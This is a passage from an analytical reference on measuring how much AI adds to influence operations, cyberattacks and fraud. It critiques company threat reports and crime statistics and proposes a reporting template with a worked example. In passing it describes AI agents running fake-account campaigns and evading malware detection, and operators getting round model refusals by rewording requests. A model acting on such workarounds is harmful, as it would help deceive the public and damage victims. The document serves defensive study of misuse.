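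#### What the comparison can't exclude

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation when it adopted AI. The slump beforehand could reflect a reorganisation, and a new manager might have brought in both AI and more staff. The operation also changed its sources, so the new mix of topics may be due as much to Fox News as to the model. Oddly, rewriting articles was faster than copying them, most likely because the operators automated the selection and publication of articles at the same time. Ordinary software could have done some of that.

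A comparison site would help show how much DC Weekly would have grown without AI. Suppose a sister site that never used AI went from 50 articles a day to 75 over the same months, while DC Weekly went from 50 to 120. DC Weekly would probably have reached 75 without AI, so AI would have multiplied its output by 1.6 instead of 2.4.

Even then, the result would concern articles, most of which were filler. Only the dozen or so invented stories could do real harm, and the study doesn't measure whether AI let the operators plant more of them. The filler could have helped those stories succeed by making the site look genuine, but participants found the site just as credible when its articles were copied. The study is strong evidence that AI can support a much larger output, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, AI increased the harm.

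### Other ways to isolate AI's effect

#### Comparing operations by the same group

An analyst can compare one group's operations that used AI with its operations that didn't, since the group's money, skills and aims are roughly the same in both. Storm-1516 would be a good candidate if it told some of its false stories with AI-generated video and others with real people on camera, because researchers can already track how much discussion each story caused.

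Comparing stories made with and without AI can mislead, because operators choose when to use it. If they hire actors for their most promising stories and use AI for the rest, AI will seem less effective than it is. The analyst also has to know which stories used AI. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Carnegie Endowment workshop where participants planned how to measure AI's effect in seven areas, from scams to elections. In six of them, they needed a way to detect AI-generated content, and the accuracy of existing methods is disputed.

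Errors in detecting which posts were made with AI make a real difference look smaller. If posts made with AI average 10 shares and others average 6, the true gap is 4. With equal numbers of each and a quarter of each kind mislabelled, the measured averages are 9 and 7, a gap of only 2.

#### Sudden loss or gain of access

Bans, outages and new model releases change which models operators can use, and the dates of these changes are known. A provider that bans several groups at different times could compare the public activity of groups it has just banned with that of groups it will ban later. If the first groups' posts fell from 100 a day to 60 while the others' stayed at 100, the ban probably caused the drop. Since banned operators can switch to another model, this estimates the uplift from one company's model, not from AI in general. The comparison also fails if social media platforms remove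 the banned groups' accounts in the same week, which is likely when companies share what they find.

The viral claim that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centres silenced Russian bots in October 2026 shows how such comparisons go wrong. Ukraine's president promoted the claim, and six of the most popular posts about it had 6.3 million views in total. Their main evidence was a chart in which automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak. Graphika points out that this traffic comes mostly from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart didn't measure social media accounts.

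Graphika counted 40,365 posts from communities linked to Germany's AfD on Sunday 11 October, compared with 42,040 a week earlier. That is a drop of 4%, whereas the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous eleven weeks. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's impressions that social media felt more pleasant. An analyst using a loss of access to estimate AI's contribution should first confirm that the operators depended on the service, then measure their output directly and compare any change with its normal variation.

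#### Time and cost of each task

Analysts can also estimate how long each part of an operation takes with and without AI. Threat reports help because they list the tasks operators gave the model. In OpenAI's June 2026 cases, these tasks included producing content, automating routine work, and writing reports for superiors.

A team might spend 30% of its time writing, 20% translating, and 50% managing accounts and finding followers. If AI makes writing and translation ten times faster, those tasks take 5 hours instead of 50 in what was 100 hours of work, and the total falls to 55. The team can then do about 1.8 times as much work in the same time. Even if writing and translation took no time, its output could only double, because everything else would still take 50 hours.

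The estimate depends heavily on how operators spend their time. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) cites a figure of almost 1,000 items a week for the Internet Research Agency at its 2016 peak, when it had a team of 400. That is 2.5 items per person per week, but one person could write that many comments in a morning. Either the count leaves out most of the agency's output, or its staff spent most of their time on other things. An analyst who assumed that each item took two days to write would greatly overestimate how much time AI could save.

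This method can show how much labour AI saves, and perhaps how much more a team could publish, but not whether the extra content would have any effect.

#### Randomised trials

Researchers could also give AI to a random half of a trial's participants, but propaganda trials have mostly randomised what readers see instead of what operators can use. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) concerns campaigns in which many accounts post the same message. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly. The paper compares operators' traditional method, copying and pasting a single text, with having AI reword the message for each post.

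The comparison is well chosen because operators without AI would copy and paste. A trial that compared AI-written propaganda with no propaganda would measure the impact of the messages, not AI's uplift. But like other persuasion experiments, this one differs greatly from a real campaign, where operators first need accounts that survive a platform's checks. Rewording might help with those checks, since identical posts are easy to detect, and a trial that guarantees exposure would miss that benefit.

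A trial built around operators' tasks could cover more steps of an operation. Researchers might recruit 200 people with marketing experience, give half of them an AI model, and ask everyone to promote a harmless cause, such as a library's reading programme, for two weeks on the same small budget. They could then count each person's posts, the real people reached and the number who signed up. This would show whether AI helps people find an audience or only helps them write. The trial would still differ from misuse in important ways, because participants could use their own names and no platform would be trying to stop them.

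### Whether distribution is still the limit

Most researchers agree that AI has increased the output of influence operations, but they disagree about whether it has increased their effect. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine known campaigns that used AI. They found that production had become faster and larger in scale, but the content was still poor, with broken text, watermarked profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters. Judging by engagement, the campaigns reached few real people. One Chinese network, which Graphika calls Falsos Amigos, used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN for 11 websites that hid where the articles came from. Some images still carried CGTN's logo.

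This is good evidence that AI hasn't made these campaigns popular, but weaker evidence that it has added nothing, because Sadek and Fulde-Hardy don't compare the campaigns' reach with their reach before AI. Some had little reach before AI. Spamouflage, for instance, was already getting almost no genuine reactions in 2020. Researchers can also recognise AI content more easily when it is bad, so they are more likely to miss good AI content.

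Engagement can also be misleading. The Chinese network Shadow Play had made more than 4,500 YouTube videos by 2023, and its channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy regard it as a failure because it attracted few genuine comments. The views may have come from bots or from people who watched without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also mention that the French agency Viginum disagreed with them about CopyCop, which Viginum thought already had very high visibility.

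Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reaches a different conclusion about quality. The company trained machine learning models to find probable pro-Russian and pro-Chinese influence accounts on X and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found that the accounts had begun to behave more like real people and used AI to add images and translate posts. Both findings may be true, because Graphika looked at campaigns that researchers had already exposed, while Two Six Technologies looked for accounts that nobody had publicly identified. The Two Six Technologies results depend on how well its models separate covert operators from sincere supporters of Russia or China.

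DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro was more sceptical, seeing little evidence that such campaigns have major effects or that language models amplify propaganda.

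Few researchers have looked for that evidence. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI could harm the information environment. More than a fifth raised the concern that it would make influence operations easier to scale. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and none of those measured the effect of a real operation. All nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments, such as tests of whether people could recognise AI-generated content. Lai and colleagues also explain that fraud is easier to study because victims and authorities were recording losses long before generative AI, while research on influence operations consists mostly of separate case studies that don't provide a baseline.

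#### The case that uplift is growing

Until recently, operators mostly used AI to make content and distributed it themselves. In the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) also opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts. According to US officials, these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage. If agents can also keep accounts active for months and build a real following, AI will reduce the cost of distribution as well as writing. Experiments in which AI models persuade people in conversation would then become more relevant, because each agent could talk to many people at once. For now, the campaigns are "crude", and no one has published a measure of how many real people they reached.

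Chatbots may give operators another way to reach people without building an audience. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets had barely covered. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. An operator who publishes on such subjects needs no followers, because the chatbot already has users. But the researchers chose these subjects for their lack of coverage, and few people may ever ask about them.

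#### The case that distribution remains the limit

The published ratings suggest that operations tend to spread furthest when they use audiences somebody else has built. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that Storm-1516's paid influencers introduce each story to communities that already want to believe it. AI can write the story, but the influencers took years to gather their followers. By contrast, the Burke Institute used AI to help build what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a credible-looking research institute, but its posts reached few people.

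If influencers will carry only ten stories a year, a group that goes from writing 20 to writing 100 still places only ten. It gains only by choosing the best ten from a larger number. That advantage could be real, especially if AI helps with the choice, as it seems to have done at DC Weekly, but it will usually be much smaller than the increase in output.

AI makes it easier to replace websites that investigators take down. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites. The new sites probably helped the operation continue, but a new website starts without readers, and the operators still needed influencers to send people there.

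Evidence from the operations exposed so far suggests that distribution is the main limit. But almost all of it comes from campaigns in which people handled the distribution, so it tells us little about what agents could do. When platforms remove a network, they could test this by counting the genuine followers and reshares its agent-run accounts gained per month and comparing them with those of similar accounts run by people. If the agents did as well at a tenth of the cost, the difficulty of distribution would protect the public less than it does now.

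## Measuring AI uplift in cyberattacks and fraud

The harm from hacking and fraud is easier to measure than a change of opinion, because an analyst can count the organisations breached, the records copied and the money taken. But many victims never report the crime, and those who do rarely know whether the criminal used AI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received 24,768 complaints in 2025 about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Only 135 of them mentioned AI. The true share could be far higher, because a payment request written by a model looks like any other.

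### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest published study of AI use by hackers, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study included only the banned accounts with enough detail about the user's methods to classify them, so accounts that Anthropic banned after one or two requests are probably underrepresented.

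The researchers took the methods described in a summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an attack. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common use was writing malware or similar tools, a broad category that includes custom scripts and software for managing many accounts automatically. It appeared in 560 accounts (67.3%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move through a network after breaking in.

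Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) correctly presents the 67.3% figure as a share of the accounts studied. The figure can't be used as the share of cyberattacks that use AI-written malware, because the sample excludes anyone who attacked without Claude. It also doesn't measure how many of the tools worked, how many the users deployed, or how many they could have downloaded ready-made.

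Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They didn't multiply the three because someone who built working malware but had no known victim would then have scored zero, and they wanted to catch such cases early. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means that scores can rise without any increase in victims. The researchers state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

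The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share doesn't show that. For example, the shares would be the same if 200 of 600 accounts had scored medium or higher in the first half and 130 of 232 in the second, even though the number of such accounts would have fallen by 70.

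The least skilled users applied Claude to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. Anthropic attributes this small gap to AI doing technical work for the user. That may be right, but the study has no pre-AI figures for comparison. It also selected accounts with plenty of detail, which would narrow the gap if it excluded unskilled users who tried only one or two techniques.

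Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of these results, so an analyst who cites both reports as evidence of attackers' AI use would count some accounts twice.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. A claim about any of these needs a comparison with the same work done without AI, and a reason to think the change led to more harm.

Speed has the clearest numbers, but to estimate the uplift in the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems, an analyst would need to know how long similar break-ins took before attackers used AI. Even a large time saving may not matter much to the victim. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that organisations in IBM's 2026 survey took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. If a victim takes months to notice, an attacker who breaks in within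 three hours instead of three days will probably steal the same data, though he will have more time to attack somebody else.

An attacker's speed matters more when defenders react quickly. In the espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can create them.

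Claims about scale often confuse targets with victims. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the same operation's planning, reconnaissance and live attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit more than 20" organisations, though some of them may only have been listed as targets.

The depth of uplift depends on what the attackers could already do. A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. At least two members were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so the case isn't clear evidence that AI let beginners do expert work.

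#### Two cases

The table compares two of Anthropic's cases by their outcomes. The first involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The second involves one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026.

| | ShinyHunters affiliates | Lone activist |
|---|---|---|
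| Operators | Several, apparently working separately | One |
| Time | 34 hours to copy login tokens from more than 40 companies | About a month |
| Victims | Roughly 200 organisations through one software supplier, thousands through another | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |
| Data | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including donor and member records |
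| Money lost | No figure | No figure |
| Comparison without AI | Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns recently needed many skilled people | The same judgement |

The number of ShinyHunters victims is a poor measure of what AI added. ShinyHunters affiliates reached roughly 200 organisations by breaking into a single supplier that held their data. If they had done this without AI, the number of victims would have been the same. AI's contribution depends on whether they could have broken in without it, and on how many other suppliers it gave them time to attack.

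ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so an analyst could compare these breaches with its earlier ones. Useful measures would be the number of suppliers breached each month, the hours from first access to theft, and the ransoms paid. Anthropic doesn't make this comparison, and the affiliates may not be the people who carried out the earlier thefts.

There is no earlier record to compare the activist's campaign with. Anthropic's judgement that it would have required a team a year earlier is plausible, given that he also built a search engine for exposing people linked to the political movement he opposed. But the search engine held tens of millions of rows of data, some of it from earlier breaches, so part of the harm to those people's privacy had already happened. A better estimate would come from asking several experienced security testers how far they could get in a month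 without AI against copies of the same systems.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) relied on a similar judgement to conclude that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. Its main example was an extortionist who may have affected 17 organisations in a month and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. These demands show what he hoped to earn, but the case study doesn't report any ransom payments, and he might have received nothing.

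#### Autonomy and harm

An attack that AI runs almost alone is not necessarily more harmful than one that a person directs, because autonomy and harm are what Anthropic calls "separate axes". For example, one attacker used AI to target about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly reduces the cost of an attack and leaves the potential earnings about the same. Criminals can then profit from attacking targets that weren't worth it before. If this is happening widely, crime statistics should show more victims and a lower average loss. None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its most capable models, so later data would better test what those models can do.

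### Outside criticism

Researchers outside the AI companies have found much less change. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels over 15 years. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled users mostly used AI to check for errors and write routine code. Beginners gained little from it because ready-made attack scripts were already available.

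An important objection to many uplift claims is that attackers already had alternatives to AI. If a beginner would otherwise have used a ready-made script or paid for an attack service, the uplift is only the difference between AI and those alternatives. Successful lone attackers are also not new. Hughes and colleagues note that individuals broke into company and government networks with surprising success in the 1980s and early 1990s, though networks then had weaker defences.

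They also argue that alarming claims about AI make the technology seem more powerful, which attracts investors and encourages regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. They are mainly criticizing talk of superintelligent systems seizing infrastructure, not Anthropic's case studies. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't make a particular case false. The same concern applies to security companies, whose surveys help sell their products.

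Anthropic accepts part of the sceptics' case, writing that the attacks in its September report "are familiar" and that none depended on an entirely new technique. But it argues that AI now does work that used to require a team, so a familiar attack costs less. It says it published the cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse.

The two sides studied different people. Hughes and colleagues left out state hackers and serious organised crime, while Anthropic chose its most notable cases. The Hughes paper also appeared in March 2026, whereas Anthropic's cases run until August. Evidence from the security company Malwarebytes falls between the two. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) quotes the company's finding that "hands-on-keyboard intrusions still dominated" in 2025, although that year also brought the first confirmed attacks run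 by AI.

The main disagreement is about how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic could help settle it by publishing what each attacker seemed able to do before using Claude, which it could often infer from the questions they asked in their first sessions.

### What population data could show

Population data cover crimes committed with and without AI, so they avoid some of the selection problems in company reports. But many things other than AI also affect these data, which makes uplift hard to isolate.

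| Data | What an AI effect would predict | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | Faster growth once capable models are available, especially in frauds that need long conversations | More reporting, cryptocurrency, growth of scam centres |
| Ransomware payments | More victims, especially small organisations, and higher total payments if the same share pay | Better backups, police action, changes in insurance |
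| Victim surveys | A larger share of randomly chosen people or companies suffering an attack | More awareness, better detection, changed questions |
| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Shorter times, especially for flaws that take skill to exploit | Better monitoring, published attack code, ordinary automation |

#### Fraud losses

Fraud makes up 85% of the losses that victims of internet crime report to the FBI. Total reported losses have grown every year since 2020.

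| Year | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the fastest growth happened before most criminals had a capable chatbot. This is evidence against a very large early effect. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, because growth might have slowed even more without AI.

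The totals also don't fit the prediction of more victims with smaller losses. From 2020 to 2025, complaints rose by only 27%, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Cryptocurrency is a more obvious cause of the increase than AI, since complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025. The largest category was cryptocurrency investment fraud, much of which comes from scam centres in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

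Within that category, the latest year does look more like the prediction. Complaints rose by 48% and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. AI may have helped scammers reach more people, but the average loss would also fall if the FBI stopped victims before they sent all their savings. The FBI runs a programme against these scams, which it credits with preventing over $500 million in losses since 2024.

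Comparing types of fraud is another way to look for an AI effect. Language models should help more with romance scams, which require weeks of conversation, than with credit card and cheque fraud. Among people over 60, losses to romance and similar confidence scams rose by 50% in 2025, while losses to card and cheque fraud more than doubled. AI can help with both, so the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect, but it shows that losses can rise quickly in a fraud that needs little conversation.

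#### The FBI's AI category

The FBI's 2025 annual report was the first to include a section on AI, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). The report counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

The FBI's definition covers any complaint that mentions AI. It could therefore include someone who bought shares in a fake AI company, even if the scammer never used AI. It would miss a victim who chatted with a model for months believing it was a person. The number could be too high or too low, and there is no 2024 figure to compare it with.

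AI-related investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI says the gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is likely, but the gap would look the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

AI-related complaints also had a higher average loss, about $40,000 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because a larger share of AI-related complaints involve investment fraud, where losses are high with or without AI. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 for all. People who lose more may also investigate the scam more closely, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

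None of these figures measures uplift, because criminals would have stolen some of the $893 million anyway.

Other estimates of total losses are much larger. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated total losses of $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same factor. If so, its AI estimate isn't independent evidence. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion for reported scams and estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

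Because so many losses go unreported, a small change in reporting can hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one. If true losses were $148 billion and victims reported an extra two percentage points of them, the FBI's total would rise by about $3 billion, more than three times the losses it labelled as AI-related.

#### Ransomware payments

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The total amount paid depends on the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay and the average payment. If AI raised attacks from 1,000 to 1,500 but better backups cut the share who pay from 40% to 25%, the number of payments would fall from 400 to 375. An analyst who looked only at payments would miss the 50% increase in attacks.

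Malwarebytes counted 8% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, a record. An increase that small could easily have happened without AI.

The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints and only $32 million in losses. It warns that the loss figure is artificially low because it usually excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Reported losses are also erratic. Among people over 60, they rose from about $43,000 to $5.6 million in a year, while complaints rose from 208 to 358. A few large cases probably account for most of that jump in losses.

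#### Victim surveys

A survey of randomly chosen people or companies would include victims who never went to the police. It could show whether attacks are becoming more common, though respondents couldn't reliably say whether AI was involved.

The best-known industry survey, IBM (2026), studied 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, so its results can't show how common breaches are. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) states that AI-driven attacks rose by 56% worldwide and that more than a quarter of organisations reported one. Some of that rise may come from security staff becoming more likely to suspect AI.

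The cost figures are also hard to interpret. IBM's announcement gives $6 million as the average cost of AI-driven breaches, while ASIS International reports the same figure as the average for all breaches, up from $4.99 million. In Britain, where 22% of organisations reported AI-generated attacks, the average cost fell to £3.13 million. IBM suggests that better defences explain the fall. That is possible, but defences could equally explain cost differences between other groups in the survey.

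#### Time from disclosure to exploitation

When a software company announces a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before customers install the fix. If AI helps attackers, the time between the announcement and the first attack should shrink. It should shrink most for flaws that used to take an expert weeks to exploit, and least for those where somebody published working attack code on the first day.

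A shorter average time to exploitation doesn't prove that attackers are getting faster. Better monitoring can shorten the average by detecting first attacks weeks earlier than before. The average for recent flaws is also too low because it omits those that attackers will first exploit next year. Analysts should therefore compare the share of all flaws, including unexploited ones, that attackers exploit within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

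How attackers get in is weaker evidence of AI uplift. The World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that nearly a third of breaches now start with software flaws, and links this to hackers' use of AI. But that share can also rise because other kinds of breach decline. If 20 of 100 breaches start with software flaws and better passwords then prevent half of the other 80, the share rises from 20% to 33% even though the number of breaches that start with software flaws stays at 20.

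### A fraud with its own comparison group

One of Anthropic's fraud cases shows what better evidence might look like. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where most profiles were AI personas presented as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. If one employee could write 800 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 210 employees to write as many.

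This is a good estimate of the labour saved, but Anthropic doesn't say how much money users spent. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to paid workers, so an investigator with the studio's records could compare what users spent after matching with a worker to what they spent after matching with a persona. The comparison would be imperfect, since another AI model suggested the workers' replies and only the workers could make live video calls.

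### What carries over from influence operations

Detection bias is much the same problem here, because a company's cyber cases also include only the attackers it caught and chose to describe. But cyberattacks leave victims, who often hire specialists to investigate. Those specialists see attacks whether or not the attacker used AI, so they could supply the comparison group missing from an AI company's records. An AI company could tell them in confidence which of their cases involved its model. The specialists could then compare those attacks with others by the same group, looking at the time taken and the data stolen. Some of the comparison attacks would have involved a different company's model, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

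Uplift in cyberattacks and fraud can also be measured by comparing the harm done with AI to the harm that would have occurred without it, but adding up the uplift for each attacker can exaggerate how much AI increased harm to society. Several gangs often search for the same exposed passwords. If AI helps one gang find a password first, that gang does more harm than it would have done without AI, but the victim might have lost the same data to another gang a week later.

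The Breakout Scale doesn't carry over to cyberattacks and fraud. Influence operators usually want people to pass on their content, but spies want to go unnoticed, and a thief can empty a bank account without anyone else hearing about it. It makes more sense to record the number of victims, the money lost, the days of disruption and the kind of data stolen. These measures should stay separate because combining them into a single total can mislead. The theft of 500 patients' psychiatric records may do more harm than the theft of ten million email addresses.

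## Writing impact and uplift into a threat report

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, but neither has a standard way to report uplift. They describe it in prose or leave it out. For example, Anthropic writes that three Iranian institutions used Claude to produce plans and manuals that would otherwise have required "a fully staffed program office". To estimate uplift from this, an analyst would need to know how many people such an office employs, or how much the institutions produced before they had Claude.

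Meta's entries on influence networks give the number of accounts it removed, their followers and the operators' advertising spending, but no spread category. Using the same fields every time makes cases easy to compare but doesn't measure impact. In 2026 Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians. Its Facebook pages had about 184,200 followers. The operators had attracted real followers with patriotic advertisements and then published political posts. Meta doesn't say how many followers saw those posts.

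In the same report, Meta analysed about a month of requests to its own chatbot that its software had flagged as risky. Nearly 92% were about developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Meta concluded that AI appears to be increasing the number of attackers by lowering the skill they need. The requests alone don't show this, because some of these people might have become hackers without AI and others may never attack anyone.

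Google's descriptions of uplift are hard to compare over time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new AI-enabled malware. The February 2026 edition again described "productivity gains", and the May 2026 edition described a move towards "industrial-scale application". These phrases don't show how much changed between November and May. Google could probably describe these changes better than most companies could, because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches for victims whether or not the attacker used AI.

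| Company | What it reports about impact | What it reports about AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breakout category for some influence operations, engagement figures | Prose |
| Anthropic | Breakout category for most influence operations, victims and stolen data for cyberattacks | Prose, organised by speed, scale and depth for cyberattacks |
| Meta | Accounts removed, followers, advertising spending | Prose about trends across networks |
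| Google | Accounts of attacks, including some it may have prevented | Prose |

### A proposed case entry

The case entry below is this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard. A company could write "unknown" in any field.

| Field | What to record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| How the company found the case | Automated detection, investigation or outside tip, with the date | To estimate how much the company finds by itself |
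| Stage at disruption | Planning, testing or live, and for how long | To see which outcomes the ban cut off |
| Spread category | The category, the evidence for it and the date it applies to | To check the grade |
| Authentic reach | A range for the number of real people, with the assumptions behind it | To compare operations of different sizes |
| Evidence of effect | Changes in opinion, discussion or behaviour, and where the company looked for them | To distinguish "no effect found" from "nobody looked" |
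| Tasks done by AI | Each task, and whether AI made the content that spread | To connect the model to the result |
| Likely outcome without AI, and without this model | Two estimates, each with its basis | To separate AI's total uplift from one company's share |
| Confidence | A separate level for each estimate | To see which numbers are weakest |
| Outside confirmation | Who checked which claims | To know what rests on the company's word |

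The stage matters most when an operation has caused no harm yet. In May 2026 Google reported that an attacker had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believed the attacker had used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this. Readers could think the exploit was harmless if the entry listed no victims and left out that Google had intervened before the planned attack.

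A company can often estimate what would have happened without its model from what operators did after a refusal. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for the radio operation in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal didn't stop the propaganda, but it may have protected the people he wanted to name. Similarly, in Anthropic's account of the Turkish election platform aimed at Malaysia, the operators negotiated milder wording after Claude objected to a defamatory document.

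A single confidence level for a whole case would hide too much, because a company may be certain who ran an operation but have little idea how many people saw it. *Survey on Countering Influence Operations Highlights Steep Challenges, Great Opportunities* (Smith and Thompson, 2020) noted that investigators don't always state their confidence even when they name a culprit.

A threat report should also specify which of its claims outside sources confirm. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft's threat intelligence team described the same method in a July 2026 report, which supports Anthropic's description of the technique but doesn't confirm how much AI helped. In the Malaysian case, the operators' own dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but nobody has confirmed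 those figures, and Anthropic warns that it couldn't verify them.

For cyberattacks and fraud, measures of the harm to victims would replace the fields for spread and reach.

### A worked example

Suppose a public relations firm runs 1,000 fake accounts on one social media platform to oppose a new airport before a local referendum. The firm posts for 10 weeks without AI and then for 20 weeks with an AI model. The AI company bans the firm, and the platform removes the fake accounts.

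During the 20 weeks with AI, the posts received 3,000,000 views. The platform estimates that 10% to 20% of those views came from real accounts (most likely 15%) and that each real person viewed the posts 5 to 10 times (most likely 7.5).

3,000,000 × 0.15 ÷ 7.5 = 60,000 people

The least favourable combination of assumptions gives 30,000 people and the most favourable gives 120,000.

The company estimates the reach without AI from the firm's earlier results. Before the firm had the model, it published 500 posts a week, with an average of 36 real views each, or 18,000 a week. With the model, it published 1,250 posts a week, but the average fell to 18, for a total of 22,500 a week. Output rose by 150% and real views by only 25%. At the earlier rate, the firm would have had 360,000 real views in 20 weeks and reached about 48,000 people, so AI added about 12,000 people.

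The company's model was also unavailable for one week, during which the firm used a competitor's and still published 1,200 posts. If those posts did equally well, the firm would have reached about 58,000 people without this company's model, so the model's own uplift was only about 2,000 people.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How the company found the case | Tip from the platform on 2 March. The company's own systems had missed it. |
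| Stage at disruption | Live for 30 weeks, the last 20 with AI. Ended on 20 March, five weeks before the vote. |
| Spread category | Two, as of 19 March. One platform, where a genuine local politics page shared one post (archived copy attached). |
| Authentic reach | 30,000 to 120,000 people during the 20 weeks with AI, most likely about 60,000 |
| Evidence of effect | None found in local news, council records or politicians' posts. No survey. If the posts changed opinions by at most 0.5 points, they changed at most 600 minds. |
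| Tasks done by AI | Writing 22,000 of 25,000 posts, including the one that spread. Employees bought and managed the accounts. |
| Likely outcome without AI | About 48,000 people reached, based on the earlier 10 weeks |
| Likely outcome without this model | About 58,000 people reached, based on the week without it |
| Confidence | High for the tasks, moderate for reach, low for both estimates of the alternative |
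| Outside confirmation | A university team found 640 of the accounts and the shared post. Nobody outside the platform has checked the share of real views. |

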